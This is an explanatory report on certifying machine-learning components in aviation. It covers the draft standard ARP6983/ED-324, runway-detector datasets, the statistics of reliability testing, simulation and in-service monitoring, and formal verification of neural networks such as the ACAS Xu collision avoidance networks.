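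Practical limits also affect the domain. Cappi and colleagues generated most of their pictures with Google Earth Studio, which could not render bad weather or realistic nights, so they restricted the detector to clear daylight. They also allowed only one candidate runway per picture, which proved to be a serious limitation. Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) note that airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic, and they extended the domain to include these airports in *LARD 2.0*, an enlarged version of the same dataset.

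Specialists review the finished domain, but they have little to compare it with. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025), EASA does not specify how to define a domain. The paper's method, applied to a collision avoidance system, produced a more detailed domain than earlier attempts at the same task. Detail matters because developers judge their data against the domain. If the domain omits the angle of the sun, a dataset with no low sun in it will pass as complete.

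### Collecting and labelling the data

Developers next write data quality requirements and collect data to meet them. Cappi and colleagues take four such requirements from the draft standard and related guidance. The requirements below are illustrative examples, although the one for completeness follows the sampling plan of LARD 2.0.

| Quality | Sample requirement for the runway detector | Sample check |
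|---|---|---|
| Source suitability | Computer-generated pictures shall be close enough to real ones to train on | Compare the detector's results on generated and real pictures of the same runways |
| Completeness | Each runway shall have ten pictures in each of three distance bands | Count the pictures for each runway and band, and list the gaps |
| Representativeness | Positions and angles shall cover their full ranges and follow a stated distribution | Plot each parameter and compare it with that distribution |
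| Accuracy | Each labelled corner shall be within two pixels of the true corner | Have a second person mark the corners in a random sample |

The completeness check has to be as detailed as the requirement. Bougacha and colleagues planned about 30,000 pictures from each of five sources, three virtual globes and two flight simulators, and kept about 110,000 of the 150,000. They rejected pictures in which the markings were missing, the runway surface rippled, or the camera was inside a hillside. Airports in the mountains probably lost more pictures than airports on plains, but only a count by runway and distance would show this.

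Whether a dataset is representative depends largely on the distribution the developers choose. Bougacha and colleagues sampled positions evenly across the allowed ranges, so the edges of the approach are as common in their data as the middle. Real aircraft stay close to the centreline most of the time. Even sampling is good for training because it includes many awkward positions, but a test set sampled the same way averages performance over approaches that airliners seldom fly. To estimate the error rate in service, developers need a second distribution taken from real traffic.

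Checking one parameter at a time can also miss a gap in the data. A dataset might include pictures taken from far away and pictures taken in a steep bank, but none taken in a steep bank from far away. LARD 2.0 allows 30 degrees of bank at long range and only 10 close to the runway, so bank and distance have to be checked together.

Cappi and colleagues checked representativeness by comparing their training set with their test set. The two had similar distributions of runway size and position, except that runways in the test set's real pictures tended towards the bottom right, apparently because of where the cameras sat in the cockpits. This comparison is a valid check only if the test set itself represents the domain. If both sets lacked the same kind of runway, they would still match.

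Labels need their own checks. Bougacha and colleagues started from a public database of runway corners that was often wrong by a few metres, and each virtual globe or simulator placed the same coordinates slightly differently. They therefore rendered every runway threshold from directly above, once for each globe or simulator, and removed the bad pictures by hand. They marked the threshold stripes in 500 pictures, trained a network on those to find the stripes in the rest, and calculated the corner positions from its output. This saved a great deal of labour, but any consistent error in that network would be in both the training labels and the test labels, so the runway detector's test score would not reveal it.

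### Keeping the test data apart

Developers divide the data into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the weights, the validation set to choose between versions of the model, and the test set to measure how well the finished model performs. EASA wants the sets to be independent, though for less critical functions it would accept some overlap between the test set and the other two.

Bougacha and colleagues divided the pictures by airport, with about half of the airports reserved for testing, because a random split would not make the training and test sets independent. Two pictures of the same runway, taken a second apart, could end up in different sets, and a network that had memorised the buildings around the airport would get a good test score. Dividing by airport also makes independence simple to check, since it only requires confirming that no airport code is on both lists.

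### Training the model and testing it

Developers choose the structure of the network, train it, and record the settings and data they used, so that an auditor can trace how they produced each version. They may not have to qualify the training software. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA expects qualification if an applicant claims credit for the training environment, but prefers applicants to rely on that environment as little as possible and focus on the fixed model it produces.

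Verification checks the trained model against its requirements on the test set. Bougacha and colleagues trained two detectors with the same structure and settings, one only on runways inside the operational design domain and the other also on runways just outside it. They scored both with average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector draws more correct boxes and fewer false ones. On runways inside the domain, the detector trained only on such runways scored 0.967 and the other scored 0.870.

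The second detector lost points mainly because it detected runways just outside the domain, which the scoring counted as false detections. It found 7,808 of the 8,178 runways in that outer band, whereas the first found 4,632. Which detector is better depends on the use. The extra detections are a nuisance if the next stage needs only the runway the aircraft is lined up with, but they could be valuable if a gust pushes the aircraft slightly outside the domain. The constituent requirements must specify which case matters before anyone can say that a detector has passed.

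### Converting the model for the aircraft

The first V ends with a model description that specifies exactly what the avionics engineers must build. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) explain in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* that this description must define every operation in the network and how they fit together, without depending on the training software.

An exact description matters because computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of operations can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real computers keep more digits, but a network does many thousands of such sums. A description can therefore specify not only the mathematics but also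 the number format, the order of the operations, and even which processor circuits carry them out.

Engineers can either copy the model exactly or show that the differences do no harm. Suppose the runway detector may misplace the box by 5 pixels on average, and the trained model averages 4 on the test pictures. For any picture,

error of aircraft version ≤ error of trained model + difference between the two versions.

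If the two versions never differ by more than 1 pixel on the test pictures, the aircraft version's average error on them cannot exceed 5 pixels. The engineers can then rely on the earlier accuracy tests without repeating them. Valot and colleagues derive similar margins for other common measures of error.

Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA have taken another model through the second V, which is further than published work on the runway detector goes. Helicopters have no scale on board, so the model estimates the aircraft's weight at take-off from 14 measurements, such as speed and engine power, taken at 25 steps half a second apart. The team assumed assurance level C.

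The team first had to change the network because some of its internal functions were slow to compute and others could produce numbers too large for the chosen format. They replaced these with functions that cut off every value below 0 or above 1. The changed model is slightly different and may need further training to regain its accuracy.

The engineers also stored the weights in a data file separate from the code. They can then retrain the model without changing the code, as long as the new weights stay within the limits they designed and checked the code for. The retrained model would still have to pass its accuracy tests, but keeping the weights separate could reduce the cost of updates, a common worry about certified machine learning.

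The team required an exact copy of the trained model and compared outputs across nine combinations of processor, compiler and number format. In eight, the outputs matched the trained model's to the last bit on every test sample. In the ninth, the compiler had merged each multiplication with the addition after it, which changed the rounding. With merging turned off, those outputs matched too. Reading the source code would not have revealed the problem, because the code was the same.

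### Testing after integration

Engineers then test the installed constituent against its requirements. For the weight estimator, the requirements included accuracy, running time, the size of intermediate numbers, and the effect of tiny changes in the input. The average error was 1.9% of the maximum take-off weight, against a limit of 3%. The team measured this error on the trained model and applied the result to the aircraft version on the grounds that the copy was exact. However, they showed exactness only on the test samples, and they left the worst-case running time for a full certification project.

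The developers would next test the runway detector with the rest of the aircraft's equipment, using the real camera instead of stored pictures. A dirty lens or a reflection in the windscreen might produce pictures unlike any in the dataset. If so, the developers would have to collect more data or narrow the domain, and then repeat the affected steps.

### What the first issue covers

The committee has limited the first issue of ARP6983 / ED-324 to supervised learning and to models that do not adapt in service. This issue applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to air traffic systems. According to SAE International and EUROCAE, developers may not use it if the hazard assessment calls for more than level C. A runway detector that helps a pilot who has other landing guidance might qualify.

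The restriction to supervised learning excludes one of the helicopter system's safeguards. A second model recognises unfamiliar flight data, so that the aircraft does not rely on the weight estimate when it shouldn't. This model uses unsupervised learning, so the standard does not cover it, even though it covers the estimator that the model protects.

The first issue of the standard also leaves out information security and human factors. EASA expects applicants to address both, so following the standard alone will not satisfy EASA.

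### A standard still in draft

The committee began work in 2019. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022) sets out the development process at the core of the committee's work and compares the committee's objectives with existing guidelines from aviation, carmaking and other industries. Only three of these guidelines covered more than half of the objectives, so the committee could not simply adopt one.

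The first SAE ballot ended on 7 April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE opened its own consultation on 1 August. It ran until mid-September, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). The committee then planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026 and publication in June.

ARP6983 / ED-324 missed the June date and is still unpublished as of early December 2026, so applicants have to work from drafts and EASA's concept papers. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), a paper from October, describes the standard as a draft. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's web page, does too, and it gives a new target of 31 December 2026 and lists a meeting for 7 December.

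EUROCAE has set the same December target for its companion reports on security and human factors. Its reports on reinforcement learning and worked use cases are due in June 2027, and newcomers would probably find the one on use cases most useful.

### Can a good process replace measurement?

The FAA's complaint that the draft puts process ahead of the finished product has some basis. In a mailing-list post, *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, Pai (2023) described the document's purpose as process assurance guidance, and EUROCAE called it a "Process Standard" in its 2025 consultation. The FAA does not seem to have objected from the start. SAE Update (2024), SAE's own newsletter, reported that the draft had "robust backing" from regulators, including the FAA. Bezzecchi and colleagues had reported the FAA's concern by September 2025.

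At an FAA meeting in August 2025, the committee defended its approach by arguing that system-level requirements already govern performance and data quality, that developers must demonstrate more when a failure would be more serious, and that the level C limit contains the risk from a new technology. It also called the approach "performance-based" because, in its view, safety in machine learning means meeting thresholds and accepting a stated amount of error.

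On this view, a deployed model is software that is either correct or incorrect. A runway detector that meets a 97% requirement would therefore count as correct even though it sometimes outputs bad boxes. That is acceptable only if the safety engineers have planned for the bad boxes, so the committee's argument depends heavily on work outside the new standard.

The runway experiments offer a way to test the FAA's concern. Bougacha and colleagues trained eleven detectors with the same structure and settings, varying only the source of the pictures. The detector trained on pictures from the flight simulator X-Plane did well on other X-Plane pictures but poorly on pictures from every other source. They had corrected the labels, covered the approach and kept the test airports separate from the training data, as they had for the other ten detectors. They found the weakness only when they tested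 the detector on pictures from other sources.

The developers arguably should have checked whether X-Plane was a suitable source of pictures. The obvious way to check is to measure how the detector performs on pictures from another source, so in this case the process works only if it includes a measurement of the product.

The FAA's preferred evidence has a weakness too. The detector trained on all five sources had the best average score, but every picture in that test was computer-generated, so the score doesn't measure how well the detector would perform with a real camera. Cappi and colleagues left the comparison of generated and real pictures for future work. To judge how informative a test result is, people need records of the process that show where the test pictures came from, who labelled them and which ones the developers threw away.

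Reviewers cannot find mistakes in a neural network by reading its weights, so a good process cannot replace measured performance as it can with conventional software. It can, however, make the measurements credible.

*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA report written partly to inform the FAA, asks for records of the requirements and data, as well as performance results during development, after training, and after conversion for the aircraft. It does not specify how much evidence is enough for a given level of risk.

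The helicopter team had to decide this for themselves. They chose to show with 99% confidence that the model's true average error was within 5% of the measured one. They calculated that this would take at least 1,811 test samples, and used 2,110. Another team could choose a looser target and need far fewer samples.

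## What tests and statistics can show about reliability

The helicopter team needed about 2,000 samples to measure an average error. Showing that a dangerous failure is rare takes far more testing, because the test has to run long enough that an inadequate system would probably have failed.

### What a clean test record is worth

Suppose a system has the same small probability λ of failing in every flight hour, and what happens in one hour has no bearing on the next. The probability that it gets through n hours without a failure is

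(1 − λ)ⁿ ≈ e^(−λn)

After n hours of testing without a failure, testers can set an upper limit on the failure rate λ. They usually choose the rate at which a failure-free run of that length would have only a 5% chance of happening. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 0.05 gives λn = ln 20, or 2.996, so the 95% upper limit on λ is about 3/n per hour.

| Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | One aircraft flying non-stop | 100 aircraft flying 10 hours a day |
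|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ (minor) | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 days |
| 10⁻⁵ (major) | 300,000 | 34 years | 10 months |
| 10⁻⁷ (hazardous) | 30 million | 3,400 years | 82 years |
| 10⁻⁹ (catastrophic) | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 8,200 years |

These figures assume that no failures occur during testing. A single failure raises the 3 in the formula to 4.7, and if the developers change the software in response, the earlier test hours come from a different version than the one they intend to sell.

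In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the classic statement of the problem, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a 10-hour mission. They would expect to wait over a million years for the first failure if they tested one copy, and 114 years even if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

A possible shortcut is to fix each bug as it appears, plot the falling failure rate, and extend the line. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first correction to 0.08% after the sixth. They estimated that the program would reach the target after 23 corrections, but that finding the last of those bugs would take more than 300,000 years. This method suits neural networks even less, because retraining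 can change all the weights at once and introduce new errors while it removes old ones.

The reliability of some software is easier to measure. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Butler and Finelli also allow for an exception. If a program receives one input a day in service, testers who can try ten a second could reach the 10⁻⁹ target in 16 months. Testers can likewise run stored pictures through a camera network much faster than it would receive them in flight. But they need new pictures as well as computing time, and collecting those pictures requires flights.

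No affordable test programme can show by itself that a level A function meets the 10⁻⁹ limit. Conventional level A software relies on rigorous development instead, but that depends on readable requirements and code, which a trained network lacks. Butler and Finelli saw two options, relaxing the requirement to a level that tests can reach or giving up on measurement, and liked neither. Designers can come close to the first option by surrounding a network with safeguards that make the consequences of its failures less serious. Even then, demonstrating the limit for a major failure condition takes 300,000 hours of testing without a failure.

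### From one image to one flight hour

Developers measure a network's errors per image, while the safety assessment needs failures per flight hour. Butler and Finelli give the conversion for a program that fails as soon as it gets one input wrong. If p is the probability of error per input, K the number of inputs per hour and t the number of hours, the probability of failure is

1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ Ktp

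The approximation holds when Ktp is small. A camera network that processes ten images a second receives 36,000 an hour. To stay within 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, it could get at most one image in 3.6 billion wrong. Image networks make errors far more often than this, so designers let the system act only when the results from several images agree.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through the example of a system that warns pilots when they are taxiing towards a no-entry sign. A missing warning is a minor failure condition because the pilots are also looking out for signs. The assessment divides the allowed failure rate among the parts of the system and accounts for an average of two signs per flight. The network and its filter may therefore miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations.

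The filter takes twelve successive images and reports a sign if the network found one in at least six of them. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign seven times or more. If the images are independent and the network misses the sign in each with probability p, the probability of failure is

P = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(12−i), summed from i = 7 to 12

Here i is the number of missed images, and C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images from the twelve. The system meets its limit as long as p is no more than about 12.4%. Pai sets the requirement at 10%. In theory, even if the network misses one image in ten, the system with the filter then misses only about one sign in 20,000, which is the value of P.

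Requiring more hits in the filter reduces false alarms but increases missed signs. The table uses assumed error rates of 10% for missing the sign in an image that contains one and 10% for reporting a sign in an image that doesn't. The false-alarm rate is hypothetical because Pai leaves false alarms for future work.

| Hits needed out of 12 | Chance of missing a real sign | Chance of a false alarm in one window |
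|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 290,000 | 1 in 230 |
| 6 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 1,800 |
| 7 | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 20,000 |

A taxiing aircraft passes few no-entry signs and usually has none in view, so there are many more opportunities for false alarms than for missed signs. Pilots who get a false alarm every day may start to ignore real ones.

For a system that outputs a position or an angle, somebody also has to decide how large an error counts as a failure. Acubed's *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing*, an early account of an Airbus project, points out that an error of 0.1 degrees is large when the glideslope range is only 0.7 degrees either way. If a detector's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, 4.6% of them exceed 0.2 degrees, 0.27% exceed 0.3 degrees, and about 6 in 10 million exceed 0.5 degrees. The same detector's failure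 rate is therefore about 80,000 times lower with a threshold of 0.5 degrees than with one of 0.2 degrees.

The last of those figures depends entirely on the bell curve being accurate far from its centre, where testers have almost no data. In *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) examined the errors of a real camera-based landing system made by the Swiss company Daedalean. They found that the errors followed a bell curve fairly well, and departed from it mostly at the extremes, which are the errors that matter for safety.

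### Why a thousand frames are not a thousand tests

All the calculations above assume independent samples, but successive pictures from one approach look much the same, so a network that misreads one will probably misread the next.

Balduzzi and colleagues measured how long an error typically lasts. They estimated the correlation between the error at one moment and the error some time later, then added up the correlations over all delays. The result, the integrated autocorrelation time, is roughly how far apart in time two frames must be to count as separate samples. For five of the quantities the network estimates, it was between 2.7 and 3.5 seconds.

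If errors last three seconds, 18 consecutive frames filmed at six frames a second contain about as much information as one independent sample. Balduzzi and colleagues estimate that collecting a million frames at that rate would take 46 hours of flying with a runway in view, and that 20 annotators would need about six weeks to label them. If the frames were all independent and the network got every one right, the 95% upper limit on its error rate would be 3 in a million. With three-second errors, the million frames are equivalent to about 56,000 independent samples, and the limit rises to 54 in a million. Filming at 30 frames a second would cut the flying time to nine hours, but the million frames would then be equivalent to only 11,000 samples.

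Some causes of error last much longer than three seconds. Balduzzi and colleagues left one runway out of their error statistics because the network was consistently wrong about it, probably for lack of training data. Testing the network on another thousand pictures of that runway would have confirmed the problem but provided no information about its errors on other runways.

*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes a runway detector built by Xwing, a company developing an autonomous cargo aircraft. The test set held 3,488 real images from nine flights. If a detector handled every image correctly, and errors arise independently in each image, testers could say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 1 in 1,200. If errors instead come from conditions that last a whole flight, they could say with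 the same confidence only that it fails on fewer than about 28% of flights. The test set is too small to show which assumption is right.

Durand and colleagues at least keep all images from one landing in the same dataset, but they deliberately train on every runway the aircraft will use. This is sensible for a cargo airline with fixed routes, although good test results are then little evidence of how well the system would work at an airport added later.

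Dependence also undermines the filter in the no-entry example. The aircraft must detect the sign from 85 metres away, a distance it covers in 5.5 seconds at top taxi speed. The pilot needs three of those seconds to react, so all twelve images come from less than 2.5 seconds. If errors last as long as they did in Daedalean's landing system, the twelve images give the filter about as much information as one image would.

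A network might never recognise one sign in ten, perhaps because those signs are faded, and always recognise the rest. It would miss 10% of images, as Pai's requirement allows, but it would also miss 10% of signs, which is 500 times the limit. Pai acknowledges that camera images are not independent. He argues that the binomial formula is still valid for setting requirements, but not for showing that the finished system meets them. Testers have to check whole encounters with signs. By the 3/n rule, they would need 15,000 independent encounters without a miss, even for a minor failure condition.

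The Kalman filter in Daedalean's landing system has a similar weakness. It combines each new measurement with a prediction from the aircraft's recent movement, and its designers assumed that measurement errors are independent over time. Averaging 18 measurements reduces the typical error by a factor of about four if their errors are independent, but not at all if they all have the same error. The filter's estimate of its uncertainty shrinks just as much in either case. Balduzzi and colleagues recommend filters designed for correlated errors.

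### When a generalisation bound is useful

A generalisation bound limits how far a model's true error rate can be from the measured one. Pai uses a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality:

Pr(|R − r| > ε) ≤ δ, where δ = 2e^(−2nε²)

- Pr means "the probability that".
- R is the true error rate, the share of wrong answers over all the inputs the aircraft will meet, with common inputs counting for more than rare ones.
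- r is the share of wrong answers in the test set.
- n is the number of independent test samples, drawn from the same mix of inputs.
- ε is the tolerance, the largest gap between R and r that the developers will accept.
- δ is an upper limit on the probability that the test set misleads them by more than ε.

In the no-entry example, the network may miss at most 12.4% of images, and at most 10% in testing. Pai sets the tolerance at half the difference, or 0.012, and δ at 1 in 1,000. The formula then requires 26,393 independent samples, which is a lot of work but possible.

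The same formula is almost useless for small error rates. With 26,393 samples, even a perfect test score guarantees only that the true error rate is below 1.2%. Reducing the tolerance to 1 in 10,000 would take 380 million samples, because a tolerance 10 times smaller needs 100 times the data. The zero-failure formula needs only 69,000 samples for the same limit and confidence, provided the network gets them all right. Hoeffding's inequality requires more because it must hold for any error rate. Pai describes his sample size as a pessimistic worst case.

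Developers would prefer a bound that uses the training data, since they already have a lot of it. But the training program chose the network because it did well on those examples, so its error rate on them understates its true error rate. A simple correction is to require that the bound hold at once for all N networks the program could have chosen, which changes δ to 2Ne^(−2nε²). For a network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, N is 2 to the power of 32 million. With 100,000 training pictures and δ at 1 in 1,000, the tolerance ε is 10.5, or 1,050 percentage points. The bound is then useless, because the true and measured error rates can never differ by more than 100 percentage points.

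Researchers have found tighter bounds of this kind, but Balduzzi and colleagues still consider them much weaker than direct testing. They cite one that guaranteed little more than 5% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for a network that scored 65% in validation. They recommend estimating performance with a large test set and using complexity-based bounds mainly as a warning that a network may be too large for its data.

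### What MLEAP tested

The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) describes two years of experiments for EASA on data, generalisation and robustness. The experiments covered three tasks: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding dents and lightning damage in pictures of aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft. The collision task used ACAS Xu, a system with large tables of advice that a small network can learn to imitate. The targets were to get at most 10% of words wrong in transcription and to reach 95% accuracy in damage detection.

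The researchers reviewed more than 80 sources on judging whether a dataset is complete and representative, and identified more than 15 factors that affect the answer. They tried the most promising methods on small practice datasets, then on larger ones, then on the aviation tasks. The methods gave some insight into images and tables of numbers, but did not help with speech. None could isolate the effect of even a few factors, and all of them needed an expert to interpret the results. The project therefore recommends checking data against the operational design domain first, then using the trained model's mistakes to find what is still missing.

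Daedalean's project shows why a dataset's completeness is hard to measure. Balduzzi and colleagues divided three position parameters into ten intervals each, which made 1,000 boxes, and found data in about 700. Most of the empty boxes were positions too dangerous to fly. With one interval per parameter, the same dataset would have scored 100%, so a coverage figure means little unless the developers also state the size of the boxes. Adding sun angle, also in ten intervals, would raise the number of boxes to 10,000.

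The MLEAP researchers selected several generalisation bounds, compared them on a practice problem and then applied them to the aviation tasks. For moderately sized networks, the bounds could be precise enough to give confidence that test performance would hold on new data, but for deep networks the results were inconclusive. Some bounds based on the size of a network's weights rated networks as worse when they generalised better. The researchers also tried two ways of correcting an unbalanced ACAS Xu dataset, and neither clearly improved generalisation.

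The project compared three ways to assess robustness: statistical tests, formal methods that prove properties mathematically, and field trials that rely on human judgement. Statistical tests are the easiest to set up but can sample only a tiny part of the possible inputs. Formal methods give stronger guarantees, but mostly for small regions around particular inputs. Field trials show how the system behaves in realistic conditions. The researchers recommend combining methods and would accept field trials as the main evidence only for less critical uses.

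These results support EASA's general approach but don't provide the numbers an applicant needs. The project also warns that 95% accuracy means little until someone checks how the 5% of errors are distributed. A filter may remove scattered errors, but it will not remove the same number of errors concentrated on one runway.

### Simulation as test data

A simulator can produce thousands of the steep, badly aligned approaches that test pilots avoid, all overnight. Durand and colleagues used one to estimate how often their runway detector would fail. Their safety assessment allowed one missed runway in 10,000 approaches and assigned level C. If flights last two hours, that rate is 5 × 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, five times the limit for a major failure condition. To meet the limit, the rest of the landing system would have to catch at least four out of five such failures.

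Choosing simulated approaches at random would waste most of them on easy cases. The team used a method called Bayesian safety validation, which proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the detector on a few simulated approaches at different distances and glide slopes.
2. It fits a statistical model that predicts where the detector will fail.
3. It picks the next approach where a test would be most informative, such as near the predicted boundary between success and failure, and updates the model.
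4. It adds up the predicted failures, counting each according to how often aircraft fly that kind of approach.

The team stopped an example run early, after 33 rounds, and estimated 5.8 failures in 1,000 approaches, 58 times the limit. They said an applicant with this result could activate the detector only within two nautical miles of the runway, where it would meet the requirement, or improve the model. If the applicant chose to improve the model, the testers should describe the failures to the developers only in general terms, because training on the failed test cases themselves would make the next test overstate the improvement.

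The estimate depends on the team's assumptions about how often each kind of approach occurs, and on whether the detector responds to simulated pictures as it does to real ones. Durand and colleagues propose to check the simulation's realism by flying the approaches the method selected, including some near the predicted failure boundary, and comparing the results. They also reserve the final test set for real pictures. Acubed reported that a network trained only on synthetic images did surprisingly well on real ones, but the detector that Bougacha and colleagues trained on X-Plane pictures failed even on pictures from other simulators.

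Comparing a simulator with a few dozen real flights can show that the simulator is unrealistic, but confirming a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 real approaches without a failure. Xwing's cargo airline was making more than 400 flights a week in 2023, so it could have collected that many in about 75 weeks by running the detector in the background while pilots landed the aircraft. To confirm a rate of one in a billion, the same airline would need over 140,000 years.

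### Recent work on landing by camera

Researchers have tried to make landing networks estimate their own error on each image. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) train a network to output a probability distribution for the position of each runway feature instead of a single point. They then check whether the distributions are well calibrated, which would mean that the true position would fall inside the 95% regions 95% of the time.

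*From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) presents a method for adding calibrated uncertainty to existing networks after training. It converts uncertainty in the image into a 95% region for the aircraft's three-dimensional position. The method was better calibrated on runway images than on the others in the paper. The paper attributes this to the limited geometry of a landing and to runway features rarely being hidden.

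Calibration helps a navigation system weight each picture appropriately, but a 95% region is much less strict than an aviation safety limit. A few hundred independent pictures are enough for a rough check that about one position in 20 falls outside the region. Checking a region that should miss the position only once in 100,000 pictures would take 300,000 independent pictures with no misses.

Published results are also hard to compare. Bougacha and colleagues note that studies of landing by camera typically use private data or a single simulator, and rarely describe the operational design domain in detail. Without that description, readers cannot tell which mix of approaches an error rate refers to. Outside aviation, Alecu, Bonnin and colleagues compared error rates with safety targets in one railway and one car example, and found that the networks fell far short of the targets (*Can we reconcile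 safety objectives with machine learning performances?*, 2022).

### Watching performance in service

An airline fleet flies far more hours than any test programme, so monitoring after entry into service can provide evidence that developers could not gather beforehand. It can also reveal data drift, a change in the mix of inputs. An airport might repaint its markings, or cameras from a new supplier might render colours slightly differently. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) describes drift monitoring as continuously comparing a model's inputs and outputs with a baseline from training.

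Counting failures detects drift too slowly. A fleet of 100 aircraft flying 10 hours a day accumulates 365,000 hours a year. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, it would average about four failures a year. If the rate doubled, it would average about seven, but seven failures in one year could easily be bad luck. At 10⁻⁷, doubling the rate would mean one failure in 14 years instead of one in 27.

Airlines can learn more quickly from errors that the filter corrects. If a network's misses rose from 10% of images to 12%, about 2,000 independent images would reveal the change. If errors last three seconds, collecting that many images takes less than two hours. But nobody labels images in flight. Engineers can later compare a runway detector's output with satellite navigation or the airport's radio landing guidance, but many other models have no such reference, and for those engineers can only check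 whether the inputs still resemble the training data.

Each update also weakens the evidence from earlier service. A model retrained on service data, as Agogino and colleagues envisage, may well be better than the one it replaces, but it starts with no flight hours. If a fleet needs ten months to support a limit of 10⁻⁵ but gets a new model every six months, counting hours will never support that limit unless the developers can justify carrying over results from the previous version.

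Current guidance does not solve these problems. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems*, which draws on standards and interviews with experts, found that practical guidance for the operating phase is vague or leaves the work to developers and operators. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report for the FAA, calls for better ways to manage uncertainty in models and more research on real-time monitoring.

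## Mathematical proofs about neural networks

Tests cover only the inputs that somebody tried. A formal verifier is a program that can analyze every input in a set at once. Engineers give it the network, the set of inputs, and a property that the output must have. The verifier may prove that the property holds throughout the set, return a counterexample (an input for which the property fails), or, on a hard problem, run out of time. Aviation already accepts mathematical proof for conventional software. RTCA published DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C on the subject, in 2011.

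### A proof by hand

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, illustrate their verifier with a network small enough to check on paper. It has one input x, two hidden neurons a and b, and one output y:

a = max(0, x)
b = max(0, −x)
y = a + b

An input of 0.6 gives a = 0.6, b = 0 and y = 0.6. An input of −0.6 also gives y = 0.6, so the network computes the size of x and ignores its sign. Suppose y must never exceed 1 when x is between −1 and 1. Testing cannot prove this because x can take infinitely many values.

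The method that needs the least computation, interval bounds, calculates each neuron's range separately. Here a and b each lie between 0 and 1, so y must lie between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the requirement. The output could reach 2 only if a and b were both 1, which would need x to be both 1 and −1. Interval bounds include this impossible case because they don't account for the connection between the two neurons.

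The verifier restores the connection by splitting the problem into cases according to which neurons are active. A neuron is active when it passes its sum on unchanged, and inactive when it outputs zero. Once the verifier fixes the state of every neuron, the network becomes a linear formula.

| Neuron a | Neuron b | Inputs that fit | Output y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | 0 to 1 | x | 1 |
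| Inactive | Active | −1 to 0 | −x | 1 |
| Active | Active | Only 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inactive | Inactive | Only 0 | 0 | 0 |

The requirement holds in all four cases, so it holds for every input. If the limit had been 0.9, the first case would have produced a counterexample such as x = 0.95.

Each neuron can be active or inactive, so the number of cases to check doubles with every neuron. Ten neurons make 1,024 cases, and 300 make about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that the general verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. In practice, a verifier can skip most cases, for example when bounds show that a neuron can never be active.

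Reluplex searches for a counterexample using the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear equations and inequalities. It treats the values entering and leaving a neuron as separate variables, temporarily allows them to be inconsistent, and repeatedly adjusts one to fit the other. It splits a neuron into two cases only after five such adjustments. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the neurons was enough to resolve the rest.

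### Replacing a two-gigabyte table

Reluplex was tested on ACAS Xu, the drone collision avoidance system also used in the MLEAP experiments. ACAS Xu either reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict or advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers calculated a score for each of these five advisories in each possible situation, and the aircraft follows the advisory with the best score.

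*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes the storage problem this created. Seven variables define a situation: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles, two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Even after the designers thinned out the table, it covered 120 million situations and held 600 million scores.

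| Version | Storage |
|---|---|
| Original score table | Hundreds of gigabytes |
| Thinned table | Over 2 GB |
| What would suit older certified avionics | Under 120 MB |
| One neural network | 2.4 MB |
| The 45 networks that Katz and colleagues checked | Under 3 MB |

Certifying new aircraft hardware with more memory is slow and expensive, so Julian and colleagues trained a network to imitate the table's scores. When trained with an ordinary measure of error, the network estimated the scores well but often reversed the order of close scores, and it reproduced only 72–74% of the table's turn advisories. They then increased the penalty for errors that could change which advisory was chosen, which raised the figure to 90–94%. In simulated encounters, the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, partly because it smoothed out jumps between neighbouring table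 entries.

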